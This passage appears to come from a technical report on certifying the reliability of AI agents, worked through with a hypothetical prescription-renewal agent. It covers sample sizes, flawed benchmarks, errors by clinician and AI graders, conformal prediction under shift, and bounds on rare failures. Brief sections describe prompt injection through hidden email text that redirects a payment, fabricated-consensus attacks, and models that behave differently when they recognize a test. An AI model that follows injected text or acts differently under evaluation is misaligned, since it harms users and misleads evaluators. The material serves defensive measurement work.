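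M × N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With 200 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 2,000 / 5.5, or about 364. Extra runs soon stop helping:

| Runs of each of 200 tasks | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 267 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 364 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 396 |

The effective size never exceeds 400 here, however many runs the developer performs. The formula follows from Milletarì and Kundu's calculation of the variance in an agent's average success rate. More runs reduce the part of the variance that comes from random differences between runs, but only more tasks reduce the part that comes from differences between tasks.

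Ignoring the correlation makes the upper confidence bound on the failure rate too low. If 100 of the 2,000 runs fail, the usual binomial formula gives a bound of 5.9%. With the effective sample size of 364, it gives about 7.3%. The second figure is approximate because the formula is exact only for independent cases. A developer who wants an exact bound can run each task once, in which case ten failures in 200 tasks would give a bound of 8.3%.

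Correlations in real tests are often at least this high. Li and colleagues' standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.8 for Claude Opus 5, so its 10,140 runs give about as much information as 610 independent ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is just under 0.5, and the same number of runs is equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. Gan and colleagues' results on web tasks, with 512 attempts equivalent to 39 independent ones, also imply a correlation of about 0.8. Developers learn less from repeating a task when the agent is more consistent.

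The formula also applies when patients make several requests each. If 200 unsafe requests come from 60 patients, each patient made about the same number, and the correlation within patients is 0.5, the requests provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

Repeated runs must also start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the usual formulas for pass@k and pass^k are valid only if earlier attempts do not affect later ones. If the renewal agent writes "refused, interaction with new drug" in the patient's record on its first run, the second run is much easier.

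### Studies of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They measured reliability with twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers just rephrased the instructions. A developer who tests the renewal agent only on neatly worded requests could therefore overestimate its performance with real patients.

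Not all of these metrics would be useful to a regulator. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that approves every unsafe request would get a perfect score of 1, because it fails every time. The score is also too high on average when each task is run only a few times. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average. Rabanser and colleagues intend these metrics to complement accuracy, and they leave safety out of their overall score so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters.

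The study was also small for certification purposes. One of its two benchmarks, the airline section of τ-bench, had 50 tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Even if an agent had handled all 26 correctly, the result would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below about 11%.

### Faults in benchmarks

Errors like those in τ-bench are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven in which the scoring did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task, and seven in which an agent could sometimes pass a task without the ability it was meant to test, or fail despite having it. Such problems can make performance estimates wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

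In one case a trivial agent scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. This can happen when a test checks only the final state of a database, because an agent that does nothing passes whenever the database should stay unchanged. The renewal agent's developer would have the same problem if the test consisted mostly of unsafe requests, because an agent could pass by ignoring them.

Scoring faults can also make agents look worse than they are. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a set of web browser tasks where broken scoring code underestimated performance by 28%. It also reports that additional test cases changed 41% of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The paper turns this figure into a validity score of 59% for a model of how faults accumulate. That step is doubtful because the 41% measures changes in the leaderboard, not the share of tasks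 with faulty scoring.

A coverage guarantee does not protect against wrong labels in the calibration set, because it applies to the labels as given. Developers should therefore run two simple checks before testing the agent. An agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires an action, and a clinician who follows the instructions correctly should pass every task.

### Labels from clinicians

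Clinicians' labels contain errors too. Suppose three clinicians review each episode and the majority decides. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of episodes. The errors probably won't be independent, because all three read the same record and may overlook the same missing information. If all three are always wrong on the same episodes, the panel is no better than one clinician.

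Even an error rate of 2.8% is too high for some goals, such as showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. The panel would record failures in 2.8% of a perfect agent's episodes, so even that agent could hardly ever meet this goal. If an agent really failed in 1% of episodes, the panel would record failures in about 3.7%, and most of those would be the panel's mistakes.

Clear criteria reduce these errors. The FDA also allows a reference standard to include clinical follow-up, which could reveal, for instance, that a patient started bleeding after a renewal. But follow-up would miss many unsafe renewals, because most patients who get an unsafe prescription may come to no harm. Where clinicians still disagree, a developer can calculate the bound twice, counting contested episodes first as failures and then as successes. In the Utah pilot, switching from the first physician's opinion to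 the more lenient of two opinions raised the calculated sensitivity from 75% to 90%.

Discrepant resolution, the practice of re-examining only the disputed cases, can make a test look more accurate than it is. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an imperfect older method agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers re-examine the other nine patients with a reliable method and find that the new test was right about eight. If they correct the older method's results to match, agreement appears to rise to 99.5%. But both methods were wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%. The FDA points out that the apparent agreement would improve even if researchers replaced the reliable method with a coin flip.

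The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of the agreed cases as well. In the earlier example, a second look at 10 disputed approvals found that 5 were safe, which appeared to raise the agent's sensitivity from 95% to 97.4%. Suppose the second clinician also reviews a random 170 of the 680 approvals that both the agent and the first clinician considered safe, and finds 2 unsafe ones. Scaling up by four gives an estimated 8 unnoticed unsafe approvals. If the 190 unsafe requests that the agent stopped were labelled correctly, its estimated sensitivity is then 190 out of 203, or 93.6%. This estimate is imprecise. The upper confidence bound for 2 cases in 170 corresponds to about 25 unnoticed unsafe approvals, which would lower the sensitivity to 86%.

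### Labels from AI graders

An agent can produce thousands of test episodes overnight, far more than clinicians can review. Software can check some results directly, as in Li and colleagues' database comparisons, and this is usually preferable when the right result is clear in advance. Developers increasingly use another AI model to grade the rest.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, tested GPT-4.1 as a grader. It read each question and answer once, without seeing the correct answer, and approved or rejected the answer. It approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark and the model that answered. The 94% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 32 wrong answers, but the grader also approved 93% of wrong answers to coding problems, where it could not run the code.

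Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 5% and the grader never rejects a correct result. If the grader approves 38% of the failures, the recorded failure rate is 5% × 0.62, or 3.1%. If it approves 94%, the recorded rate is 5% × 0.06, or 0.3%, about one-seventeenth of the true rate. Grading a million episodes instead of a thousand would make the recorded rate more precise but would not correct this error.

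Graders also reject correct results. On a benchmark of film recommendations, the figures Mouzouni reports imply that the grader approved 24 of 31 wrong answers and rejected 26 of 94 right ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the grader approved 73.6% of answers, and 75.2% were right. But its verdict was correct for only 60% of answers. With the same error rates, an agent that fails 5% of the time would appear to fail 27% of the time. Asking the grader up to 20 times and taking a majority vote barely changed its approval rate.

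These tests used single questions, and a long episode may be harder to judge than a multiple-choice answer. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models are probably better graders, but a developer still needs to measure the grader's errors on the agent's own episodes.

### Correcting the grader's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978, removes the effect of known grading errors. Treat the grader as a diagnostic test for failed episodes, with sensitivity Se (the share of failures it flags) and specificity Sp (the share of successes it passes). If the true failure rate is π, the grader flags a share q of all episodes:

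q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for the true rate gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A grader that flags 80% of failures and 2% of successes would record a failure rate of 5.9% for an agent that really fails 5% of the time. Correcting for those two error rates recovers the true 5%. But if the developer wrongly assumes that the grader flags 3% of successes, the corrected rate is only 3.8%. When failures are rare, even a small mistake about the grader's specificity can greatly distort the corrected failure rate.

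Correcting for a very lenient grader that catches only 6% of failures means dividing its recorded failure rate by 0.06, which also multiplies any random error in that rate by about 17.

The developer cannot use grader error rates measured on another agent either. On the same general knowledge test, Mouzouni's grader approved 86% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers but 38% of those from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Clinicians therefore need to label some of this agent's episodes to estimate the grader's error rates. The confidence bound also has to include the uncertainty in these rates, and 1,000 episodes contain only about 50 failures from which to estimate the grader's sensitivity.

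Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The grader labels a large number of episodes, N. Clinicians and the grader both label a smaller random sample of n other episodes. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate is

(average of the grader's N labels) + (average of clinician label minus grader label over the n episodes)

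The second term corrects for the grader's average error. For the grader above, the first term would be about 5.9%. Among 1,000 episodes that clinicians also label, the grader would miss about 10 failures and wrongly flag about 19 successes, so the second term is (10 − 19) / 1,000, or −0.9%. The estimate is therefore 5.9% − 0.9% = 5.0%. This method is right on average however bad the grader is, provided that the clinicians' labels are correct and both samples come from the same kind of episodes.

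A good grader also makes the estimate more precise. The variance is approximately

(variance of the grader's labels) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

If the grader is usually right, the differences are mostly zero and the second term is small. The table below assumes a true failure rate of 5%, 20,000 episodes that only the grader labels, and 1,000 that both the grader and clinicians label. The last column shows how many clinician labels would be needed for the same precision without the grader.

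| Grader | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Recorded failure rate | Equivalent number of clinician labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 4,900 |
| Fair | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 1,500 |
| Approves 38% of failures | 62% | 0% | 3.1% | 2,400 |
| Approves 94% of failures | 6% | 0% | 0.3% | 1,060 |
| Film recommendation error rates | 23% | 28% | 27% | 180 |

An accurate grader nearly quintuples the value of the clinicians' labels, while a very lenient one adds almost nothing. The last grader makes the estimate worse than one based on the clinicians' 1,000 labels alone. A weighted version of the method avoids this by giving a poor grader less influence.

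The method's usual confidence intervals are large-sample approximations. With 50 failures among 1,000 clinician labels, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 6.3%. Using the accurate grader would lower the bound to about 5.5%, but that bound would be approximate. A regulator might reasonably accept an approximate bound for an estimate in the middle of the range but refuse it for very low failure rates, where a few disagreements between clinician and grader would determine the result.

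Developers can save more work by choosing which episodes the clinicians review. The FDA's guidance describes a design in which the reference standard covers every case where two methods disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Similarly, clinicians could review every episode that the AI grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. Out of 20,000 episodes, the fair grader would flag about 1,180. If clinicians review all of these and a random 1,000 of the others, their 2,180 labels are about as informative as 4,200 from a simple random sample. Reviewing only the flagged episodes would take less work, but it would miss the 200 failures that the grader passed.

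### Independent graders

According to Innolitics, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper states that the adjudicator's expected independence from the device maker and the model's developer "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). For example, if the renewal agent runs on an OpenAI model, the agent's developer could not use another OpenAI model as the grader.

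The condition is sensible because models from one company may share blind spots, but an independent grader can still be inaccurate. On the general knowledge test, GPT-4.1 approved 86% of its own wrong answers, 67% of those from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 50% of those from Mistral Small. GPT-4.1 might favor its own answers, but it approved only 38% of the wrong answers from GPT-4.1-nano, another OpenAI model, perhaps because weaker models make more obvious mistakes.

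Innolitics, which has long lobbied the FDA to accept AI graders, suggests having clinicians label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and training a grader on those labels to handle the rest. It says the grader must be validated against a human-labelled sample. Its earlier proposal to the agency had engineers and radiologists audit the grader against acceptance rates above 95%. Overall agreement of 95% would be a poor standard for an agent that fails 5% of the time, because a grader that passes every episode would meet it. The developer should instead report the share of clinician-identified failures that the grader also caught, with a confidence bound. If the grader caught 45 of 50, the lower bound on its sensitivity is only about 80%.

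## Checking that the number holds for subgroups and in real use

Even with perfect labels, an agent can have a high overall coverage rate and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose nine-tenths of requests to the renewal agent are in English, and the agent's answer sets contain the correct label for 98% of those but only 68% of the rest. Its overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%. In every 1,000 requests, 32 of the 50 wrong sets are for the 100 requests in other languages.

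### Why no method covers every individual case

Patients would prefer a guarantee about cases exactly like their own. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it was right often enough for older patients.

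Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for almost every individual case without assumptions about the data. If exact cases never recur, any method with that guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length.

The reason is that a finite set of cases cannot show what happens at a single point. A request may look safe because all similar requests in the calibration set were safe. A second population could be identical except that requests almost exactly like this one are unsafe. The calibration set will almost certainly contain none of those, so the method has the same data in both populations and must produce the same answer set. To meet the guarantee in both, it must include "unsafe" at least 95% of the time. By the same reasoning, it must include "safe" at least 95% of the time. Both labels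 are therefore in the set at least 90% of the time, and the agent refers at least 90% of requests to a clinician.

Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker goal of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A developer can reach it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%, because even if all the errors fell on one tenth of patients, only 5% of that group would be affected. But this makes the prediction sets much larger, and the researchers proved that essentially no method does better, because the groups can be defined in any way and one of them might contain nearly all the errors.

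### Separate calibration for named groups

A developer can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, by computing a threshold from each group's calibration cases and applying it to new patients from that group. The usual ranking argument then holds within each group.

The table shows how many labelled cases the developer needs to establish, with 95% confidence for all groups at once, that the renewal agent's sensitivity is at least 90% in each group. It assumes that the agent misses no unsafe requests, that one request in twenty is unsafe in each group, and that the developer divides the 5% error rate equally among the groups.

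| Groups | Unsafe requests per group | Ordinary requests to label in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 580 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 51 | 10,200 |
| 24 | 59 | 28,320 |

Two sexes, four age bands and three languages already make 24 groups. Collecting enough requests from rare groups also takes a long time. If one of the 24 makes up 1% of patients, the developer must collect about 118,000 requests to get the 1,180 it needs from that group.

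The developer could calibrate separately for each sex, age band and language, which makes only nine groups. Each patient belongs to three of them, and Barber and colleagues' method uses the most cautious of the three thresholds. This needs much less calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for combinations such as older women who write in Spanish.

### Errors in high-stakes fields

Averages can also hide errors within a single action. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, and some fields in a call matter far more than others. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads an invoice from an email, where hidden text redirects the payment to a new account. Text from an email may legitimately affect the wording of a reply, but it should not determine which account gets paid.

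They sort fields into roles, such as target (where the action goes), credential and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safeguard allows the change. In their data, about 12% of fields were targets, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of targets. On one benchmark, a safeguard with a 10% overall limit held violations to 2.9% of fields but let through every attacked target field.

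The researchers' remedy is to set a separate threshold for each role. With n calibration fields in a role, the lowest average violation rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Each model had 145 to 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit, but no more than 22 credential fields for calibration. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires about 300 fields, and all six models together had only about 91 credential fields. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the certificate covers the pool and not credentials alone.

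Without any defense, the agents completed 35% of tasks. With separate thresholds, that fell to 10% if the safeguard rejected suspicious calls and to 25% if it restored trusted values instead. The guarantee does not cover an agent that calls the wrong tool or leaves out a necessary action.

For the renewal agent, the patient's identity, the drug and the dose should each have their own error limit. If a prescription has ten fields and the developer reports a 1% error rate averaged across them, the dose could be wrong in 10% of prescriptions.

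### New sites and patients

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The most familiar example of this assumption failing is when a system is used at a new hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, calls loss of accuracy at new sites "an expected consequence of dataset shift".

The size of the loss varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies of imaging models, cleared or not, and all six models did worse on outside data. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals. Another model's sensitivity stayed at about 85% in a group of older trauma patients, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. With the same drop in specificity, the renewal agent would stop 285 of every 950 safe requests instead of 57.

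Some evidence also comes from cleared devices. IDx-DR, for example, was less sensitive in clinics than on laboratory data. Researchers from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center tested FDA-approved breast imaging tools in ordinary clinical use. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), their findings suggest that the tools may fall short of published results, especially at centers that see many women who have had breast-conserving treatment.

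Differences between products can be even larger than differences between sites. In *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, Hall (2026) reports that seven commercial products for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays had sensitivities between 20.8% and 77.8% on the same cohort. A hospital therefore learns little about one product from the published accuracy of another.

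### Users who adapt, and effects of the agent's own actions

Patients may learn how to get a renewal. If the agent refuses a request after a patient mentions a new drug, the patient might leave it out next time. Suppose the agent stops 95% of unsafe requests, but then a tenth of the patients making them start to hide the relevant fact, and the agent misses all of those. Its sensitivity drops to 85.5%, although neither the agent nor the patients' health has changed.

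The agent's actions can change later cases even when nobody is trying to influence it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's actions shift the distribution of later steps in an episode. Calibrating on whole episodes solves that problem only if one episode does not affect the next. When the renewal agent approves a prescription, the patient may skip a visit at which a clinician would have updated the record. After a year of skipped visits, a record that lists no interacting drugs is weaker evidence of safety than it was during calibration.

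### Hostile inputs

An attacker can choose the cases where the agent is weakest. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models to 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions. Coverage fell to 74% when they asked the same questions with a fabricated conversation added, in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

A more selective attack is harder to notice by monitoring average coverage. An attacker who did not know the right answers could target the tenth of questions on which the models were least confident and cut coverage on those from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

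Hu and Su also tested the rule of acting only when the answer set contains a single answer, in cases where the fake conversation had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong. Four models combined acted on the wrong answer in 12% of these cases, while the largest model they tested did so in 71% when used alone. With a target of 95% coverage, the combined system's rate fell to 1.9%, but it also acted far less often. The experiment used fairly small open models and an unusually one-sided conversation, so the figures may not apply to a commercial agent. The same weakness could still matter if a patient pasted in a fake exchange in which several pharmacists called a drug combination safe.

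A valid bound may give little assurance against attacks if attacks are rare. If an attacker targets 1% of fields, a 1% limit on violations holds even when every attack succeeds. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe calibrating on attacked fields alone. The resulting limit depends on the kind of attack but not on how common attacks are. One test set a 2% limit on violations in target fields. When attackers stopped leaving their text where the detector could match it word for word, a threshold set on earlier attacks allowed violations in 4.8% of those fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating Rahman and colleagues' own method on the new attacks cut violations to 0.04%, but the safeguard then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

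If a language model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its test episodes and real episodes are not exchangeable, however carefully the developer samples them.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the developer can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the density ratio

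w(x) = (how common cases like x are in use) / (how common they are in calibration)

For a new case x, calibration case i then receives the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

of the total weight. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration cases at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. The new case's own share counts as a miss, as a precaution. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

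Suppose the renewal agent's developer calibrated on 200 unsafe requests, of which 40 came from patients aged 75 or over. A new clinic has more older patients, who will account for half of its unsafe requests. The weights are 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones:

| Patients | Unsafe calibration requests | Weight of each | Missed at the original threshold | Missed at the reweighted threshold |
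|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 160 | 0.625 | 7 | 3 |
| 75 or over | 40 | 2.5 | 12 | 6 |

At the original threshold, the agent missed 19 of the 200 unsafe requests, which ordinary split conformal prediction allows when the goal is 90% sensitivity. But it missed 30% of those from older patients, so its estimated sensitivity at the new clinic is only 83%.

The weights of all 200 requests add up to 200. To use one threshold for everyone, the developer can assume that the new patient has the larger weight, 2.5. The missed requests may then have a total weight of at most 0.1 × 202.5 − 2.5 = 17.75. Missing 3 younger and 6 older patients' requests gives 3 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 16.9. If the next request in the ranking comes from an older patient, missing it too would raise the total to 19.4, which is above the limit, so the developer stops here. Estimated sensitivity at the new clinic is now 92%,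 but more safe requests are referred.

Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 40,000 / 312.5, so the 200 requests are about as informative as 128 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on aircraft noise data with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell to 82.2% after a shift, and reweighting with the true ratio restored it to 90.8%. They also estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones. Each case's weight is p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the case is new. This brought coverage to 91.0% and needed no labels for the new cases.

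However, the data had only five input variables, and the ratio is much harder to estimate for a free-text conversation. A wrong ratio undermines the guarantee. For example, if older patients actually account for 80% of unsafe requests at the new clinic, the reweighted agent's estimated sensitivity is 87.6%. Reweighting also cannot compensate for a type of patient who never appeared in calibration.

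The method also assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct labels is the same in both places. If the new clinic doesn't record over-the-counter drugs, a request that looks safe there is more likely to be unsafe, and weighting by age won't fix that. Similarly, reweighting fails against Hu and Su's attack because the attack changes only the model's scores, not the questions.

Calibrating each group separately is simpler when the groups are few and known. The developer could allow 15 misses among the 160 younger patients' requests and 3 among the 40 older patients'. Average sensitivity would then be at least 90% in each group, whatever the mix of ages at the next clinic.

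Reweighting alone gives a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. For a guarantee about one agent, the developer can divide the permitted miss rate by the largest weight, which in the example gives 10% / 2.5 = 4%. If the agent misses at most 3 of the 200 calibration requests, the developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate on requests like those is below 4%. If the weights are right, sensitivity at the new clinic is then at least 90%, with the same confidence. Without a shift, the developer could have accepted up to 12 misses.

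*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that this precaution is often excessive. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of future cases, so its weight is about 21. With methods that depend on the largest weight, 1,000 calibration cases count as about 48. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of future cases with the highest weights, which is 5.2, so the 1,000 cases count as roughly 190.

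With large samples, Pournaderi's bound improves on the cruder method of dividing the allowed miss rate by the largest weight. But with weights up to 4 and a goal of 95% coverage at 95% confidence, a general version of the bound needs about 1,100 cases before the sets can exclude any answer. The cruder method needs only 239 if there are no misses, so it may work better for a developer with few labelled cases.

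### Bounding the loss of coverage

Sometimes nobody knows how the cases have changed, only that the change is small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for this situation. The developer fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually giving recent cases more weight. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

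where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if calibration case i and the new case traded places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost. The bound itself requires no assumptions about the data.

Suppose the cases are independent and their distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each request. With 1,000 calibration requests weighted equally, the loss of coverage is at most 10 percentage points. If each request instead has 99% of the weight of the next one, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99), or 2 points. But the threshold is then less precise because it depends mostly on the last few hundred requests.

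A sudden change can make such bounds useless. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that when calibration and future cases come from different distributions, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between them. The change in patients' ages at the new clinic corresponds to a distance of 0.3, so without reweighting the guaranteed sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, although the estimate in the example was 83%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives generally tighter bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only cumulative distributions.

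The distance is also hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without knowing the densities of both distributions. Barber and colleagues accept that their bound is meaningful only if there is reason to expect a small change. A developer who submits the bound to a regulator would therefore have to defend an assumed rate of drift, and a small mistake in that assumption matters a lot when the permitted error rate is low. If the target is 0.1% and the bound allows a loss of 1 percentage point, the guaranteed maximum error rate is 1.1%, eleven times the target.

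### Shifts that the agent causes

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends reweighting to settings where a trained model influences which cases come next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends it to many rounds of this feedback. Both assume that the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed. That assumption would fail for the renewal agent if its approvals led to outdated records.

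*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a developer can know exactly how a new version of an agent differs from the old one. If the old version takes an action 20% of the time in some situation and the new version takes it 60% of the time, each such action in the old data counts three times when estimating the new version's error rate. The method uses data from a safe old version to set a cap on this ratio, then keeps the new version within it. Raising the cap shifts the agent's behavior from almost that of the old version to almost that of the new one.

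This suits a developer who wants a cautious agent to approve more renewals. However, the guarantee applies to the average loss, and the mix of requests must stay the same. The developer must also calculate the probability of each action under both versions, which may be impossible with a commercial model whose probabilities are not available. There is also no data to reweight for actions the old version never took.

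Mahrous and Di Pietro study systems that a developer repeatedly retrains on cases the systems have influenced. The number L measures how strongly the distribution of cases responds to a change in the system. For a bank that moves its credit cutoff, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the density of applicants near the cutoff. L tends to be large when people can easily change how they appear to the system.

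If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment and still exclude any answers. If L is below 1, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². A study that needs 200 unsafe requests at L = 0 might need 800 at L = 0.5 and 20,000 at L = 0.9.

These results are more useful as a warning than as evidence for a certificate. The value of L depends on how the developer measures how much two versions of the agent differ, and developers can't determine it from an ordinary test set. The guarantee also covers only the stable point that retraining eventually reaches, not the earlier versions that patients use.

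### How device regulators handle new sites and subgroups

Device regulators deal with the same problem mainly through study design. *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* describes principles from the FDA and an international forum of device regulators. Under these principles, a clinical study should include enough patients to represent the intended population by age, sex, race and other relevant characteristics, and should use a diverse set of clinics.

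The number of clinics matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose an agent meets its goal at all 10 clinics in a study, and the clinics are a random sample of those that might use it. The exact binomial bound shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent would meet the goal at 74% or more of such clinics. To raise that figure to 95%, the developer would need 59 clinics without a failure. Manufacturers rarely choose clinics at random, so even 74% is optimistic.

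Regulators can also limit the intended use to the patients and settings in the study. This remedy is blunt but reliable, and it is easier to enforce for an agent than for most devices. If the developer has tested the renewal agent only on adults who write in English, the software can refer everyone else to a clinician. The excluded patients lose the benefit of the agent, but they do not depend on a guarantee that doesn't cover them. The limit does not protect against patients who learn to manipulate the agent, or against attackers.

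Subgroup reporting is the weakest part of the current system. RAPS (2025) describes a study of 903 AI devices cleared by the FDA, of which 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study available at clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the study itself, reports that less than a third of those clinical studies gave results by sex and only a quarter addressed age groups. Fewer than one device in five therefore had published results for men and women separately. Developers of agents should not treat this record as a standard, because without a subgroup analysis a regulator cannot tell 95% in every subgroup from the 98% and 68% in the opening example.

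Larger studies are possible once a device is in use. Willemink (2026), in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, describes how Emory University researchers evaluated an FDA-cleared program that detects bleeding in the brain. They used 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals and examined performance by the size and location of the bleed and by care setting. To label the scans, they used a validated language model to extract the findings from radiologists' reports, and people reviewed some of the results. The renewal agent's developer would have no such reports, because no clinician reviews a request that the agent approves by itself.

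## Bounding rare and severe harms

The Emory evaluation used 101,944 scans, more than most developers will collect. Even if a particular kind of error had appeared in none of them, the hospital could be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 34,000 scans. Errors that kill patients may be much rarer than that, and a method that works well for a 5% error rate is of little use for bounding them.

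### The rule of three

The earlier shortcut of dividing three by the failure rate comes from the exact formula for n cases without a failure, where p is the upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, with clinicians who need five minutes to label each one:

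| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed | Time to collect them | Full-time work for one clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 300 days | 125 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 820 years | 125,000 years |

A single failure raises the 3.0 million to 4.7 million.

Ordinary split conformal prediction needs fewer cases because its guarantee holds only on average, but it still needs too many. For an error rate of one in a million, an answer set cannot exclude any label unless there are at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, every answer set includes every label, so the renewal agent refers every request to a clinician.

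Small errors in the evidence also matter far more when failures are this rare. A panel of clinicians that mislabels 2.8% of episodes, as in the earlier example, would record about 84,000 failures in 3 million episodes even if the agent never failed.

### Flight software

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

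Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. In data from one experimental program, each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold on average. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years.

How much redundancy helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If three teams write the program separately, the majority output decides, and each version fails independently once in a million runs, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, which Butler and Finelli cite, versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same objection applies when a developer uses a second AI model to check the first one's renewals.

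Testing cannot easily justify the independence assumption either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the developer might conclude that the versions are independent and fail together only about once in 10 billion hours.

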